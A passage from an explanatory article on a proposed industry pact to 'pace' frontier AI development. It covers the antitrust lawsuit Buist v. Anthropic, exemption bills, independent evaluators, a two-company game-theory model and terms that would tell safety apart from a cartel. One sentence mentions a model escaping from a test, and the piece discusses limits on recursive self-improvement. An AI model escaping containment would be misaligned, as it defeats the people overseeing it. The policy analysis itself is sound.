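| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Had spoken against the idea two days earlier |

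In his first reply, Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk's three words are quoted from *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), and Huang's dissent is reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Huang had a commercial reason to dissent, since a slowdown in training could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Zuckerberg's position appears in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026), whose title refers to the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production.

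President Trump rejected the idea, and Grech reports that he called its premise a "sick conspiracy". But on 29 September the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Zuckerberg, who had wanted no part in a slowdown, accepted the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he spoke at the White House about several layers of audits and controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An agreement on these terms raises few antitrust problems, but it doesn't slow the companies down.

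*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. If Congress set the speed limit, companies could obey it without breaking the Sherman Act and would not need an agreement with each other.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after the first essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all US subscribers to these products. They argue that an agreement to improve the products more slowly makes the subscriptions worth less.

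The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* have no secret emails or inside witness, the evidence most antitrust plaintiffs have to look for. They argue that they don't need either because the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, and the other executives' replies were the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges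 Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs date the start of the coordination to several months before the essay.

They want a jury trial, an order to stop the coordination, and treble damages, which are three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, their losses would total $240 million and treble damages would be $720 million.

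In cases like this, defendants usually ask the judge to dismiss the complaint before either side has to hand over evidence. The plaintiffs then have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible. "Dario is right" is weak support for one because it doesn't commit Musk to any limit on training, date or penalty, and a company that praises a proposal may have no intention of carrying it out. The weeks of work that Lehane confirmed are more promising for the plaintiffs, but they would have to show that the companies discussed slowing down and not only how to test models.

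Plaintiffs would also need to show that the defendants' subscribers had lost something, which would be hard if the companies kept releasing better models as quickly as before.

The plaintiffs are using the Sherman Act to challenge a private agreement to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. American law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together. The plaintiffs also don't claim that the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounds much like the safety campaigners. He told the Associated Press that AI could "kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety.

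Section 1 does not apply to what a company does alone, such as Anthropic's restrictions in June 2026 on using its top model for frontier AI research. A competitor suing over those restrictions would have to use section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation. Courts rarely find that a company with less than half of a market has a monopoly, so one company's policy could hurt its competitors in the name of safety without breaking either section.

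### Exemption, guidance or neither

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill with a narrow antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to AI companies that share information about threats. Such an exemption would help a company warn its competitors about a new attack, but it would not cover a promise to train models more slowly, because that is not information about a threat.

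Congress wrote a similar exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange information about hacking threats without breaking antitrust law. The exemption expressly excluded price-fixing and exchanges of information about "future competitive planning". An AI bill with the same terms would let Anthropic tell OpenAI how a model had escaped from a test, but not when Anthropic planned to release its next model.

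Many antitrust specialists doubt that AI companies need an exemption, even for safety work. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically varied panel of experts whether competitors who agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but saw some value in government guidance. One expert recalled a "long history" of industries setting anti-competitive standards and calling them safety measures.

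In 1980, for example, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, tried to stop a fire-safety association from approving plastic conduit, a competing product. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later allowed the plastic manufacturer's antitrust claim. Some people at the meeting may have been worried about plastic in a fire, but the steel companies would have recruited voters whether or not anyone was.

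Another expert on the Chamber's panel raised the case of the engineers, and argued that if officials could excuse harm to competition because it made people safer, they might later excuse it for any other popular social goal. This is a serious objection to letting antitrust officials decide how fast AI should develop, since they have no special knowledge of its dangers, but it doesn't apply to Congress. A third expert thought the companies had already shown they could not be trusted to remove the risks themselves, and wanted regulation in advance.

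Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao take a harder line in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the left-leaning magazine Washington Monthly. They call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. The conservative Patriot Post makes the same accusation in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which tells the companies to "stop pretending" that they need antitrust law suspended so they can form a cartel.

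Guidance would have to come from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. They have withdrawn the general guidelines on cooperation among competitors that they issued in 2000, and in February 2026 they asked the public whether to write new ones, according to a comment the Mercatus Center published. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would reassure them about the government, but subscribers could still sue, as the four in *Buist* have done. The best argument for an exemption is that only Congress could protect the companies from private lawsuits too.

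The Defense Production Act of 1950 also offers a model for supervised cooperation. It lets the government give companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. A federal official chairs the meetings at which companies draw up the agreement, which are transcribed in full. The government used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. AI companies that wanted to talk only about safety would have little reason to object to similar conditions, though they might reasonably ask officials to withhold details that would help hackers.

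### Evaluators who depend on the company

Any agreement to slow down needs someone to check that the companies keep to it. Amodei admits that Anthropic can't do this for itself. Its safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but he writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). He suggests that evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, do the checking, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

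Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks the comparison fails. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that supervisors have power over banks because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company has neither advantage. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills earned a fifth of that, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the company's own funders paid them as much as its staff, they would not be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

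Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but objects that all of his proposals also benefit Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that the company could take away any authority METR has.

Bank regulation also shows how to fix part of this problem. One of the main American bank regulators is funded by mandatory fees from banks, but the banks can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Examiners earn less than many bankers, and some leave to work for banks, so the law makes senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have examined. AI evaluators could work under the same rules. That would need legislation, and Amodei has asked for embedded evaluators to be part of it. Until then, Karpf is right that the companies could ignore an evaluator's findings or end the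 arrangement.

### A two-company example

Critics often point out that slowing down would be profitable for the leading companies. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argues more carefully that these companies may be sincere, but that extra time would also help them strategically.

Suppose two companies each have revenue of $10 billion a year. Each can race, which costs $6 billion in research and training, or slow down, which costs $4 billion. If only one races, it builds a better model and takes $5 billion of revenue from the other. The chance of an AI catastrophe during the year depends on how many race.

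| | Company A's profit | Company B's profit | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | $4 billion | $4 billion | 4% |
| Only A races | $9 billion | $1 billion | 3% |
| Neither races | $6 billion | $6 billion | 1% |

A and B each earn $3 billion more by racing, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both race. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi studies a similar problem, in which a model improves if its developer waits but the first company to release one gains an advantage. If A and B agree to slow down, each earns an extra $2 billion and the chance of catastrophe falls by three-quarters. A company that cared only about money would want this agreement, and so would one that cared only about safety, so we can't infer a company's motive from the fact that it would profit.

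Suppose there is no agreement and A values its own loss from a catastrophe at L. If B slows down, A would add two percentage points of risk by racing, so A also slows down if 2% of L is more than $3 billion, meaning L is above $150 billion. If B races, A can remove only one percentage point of risk by slowing down, so it does so only if L is above $300 billion.

A company with L above $300 billion would slow down alone. One with L below $150 billion would sign an agreement and then cheat unless someone stopped it. Between those figures, a company would race if its competitor raced but keep an agreement if its competitor kept it. Amodei's calls for coordination and refusal to pause alone fit this middle range, but a company that planned to cheat would also call for coordination.

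The example also leaves out customers. Suppose slower progress costs them $10 billion a year because they have to use worse AI. The companies together gain $4 billion, so without the risk of catastrophe the agreement would do $6 billion of net harm. If a catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, the agreement is worth having only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. In the example it lowers the risk by three points, but if the danger were much smaller than the companies said, they would be running an ordinary cartel and justifying it on safety grounds.

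### Would the agreement hold?

Cartels tend to break down because each member gains by cheating. OPEC members have often pumped more oil than they promised. Hoffman doubts that an AI cartel would ever form, because technology executives seem naturally inclined to compete fiercely. Meta's refusal would make cheating even more tempting for members, because they would be losing customers to a competitor outside the agreement.

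Chinese companies are a bigger obstacle. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was about three months behind a comparable closed one in December 2026. If the leading American companies stopped improving their models and the Chinese developers kept their pace, customers could download an equally good model by the spring. The American companies would then struggle to keep prices high for long, which weakens the claim that they are forming a cartel. But the agreement would also stop making the world safer once someone outside it had caught up. Amodei proposes including China if possible and restricting its supply of advanced chips. Chip controls would make the slowdown last longer, but they would also protect a cartel if the companies had formed one.

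Good inspections can help enforce safety limits, but an evaluator inside every company could also help a cartel's members check on one another, much as published concrete prices did in Denmark. Evaluators should therefore be able to report that a company has broken a safety limit, but not to share its prices or release dates.

### Terms that would separate safety from profit

The terms of an agreement are better evidence of its purpose than the speeches in favour of it. A company that wanted only safety would accept conditions that would make a cartel pointless:

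| Question | Terms that suit safety | Terms that suit a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What do the companies limit? | Specific dangerous work, such as letting AI automate AI research, until a model passes agreed tests | Prices, release dates or improvement in general |
| Whom does the limit affect? | The leaders, while companies behind them may catch up | Challengers as much as leaders |
| What do the companies tell one another? | Test methods, incidents and weaknesses | Prices, customers and product plans |
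| Who checks? | Inspectors whom the companies can't choose or dismiss | The companies themselves |
| Who gets the money they save? | Safety researchers, or customers through lower prices | Shareholders |
| When does it end? | On a fixed date, unless officials renew it in public | When the companies decide |

Letting challengers catch up would sometimes be unsafe, because a careless company could reach the frontier while the careful ones waited. A safety agreement would therefore have to make newcomers pass the same tests as the leaders once their models were as capable, but it should not stop them before that point.

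The condition about money is the most useful test of a company's motives. In the example, each company saves $2 billion by slowing down. If the agreement required each company to spend those savings on safety research, it would earn $4 billion, the same as when racing. A company that cared only about profit would then have no reason to sign, but one that feared a catastrophe still would, because the agreement would greatly reduce the risk.

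Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may mean only that a careful company should not fall behind a careless one. The condition about money would allow that. If he also means that the companies should keep the money they save, customers would be paying for the slowdown, and the plaintiffs in *Buist* would have a stronger case.
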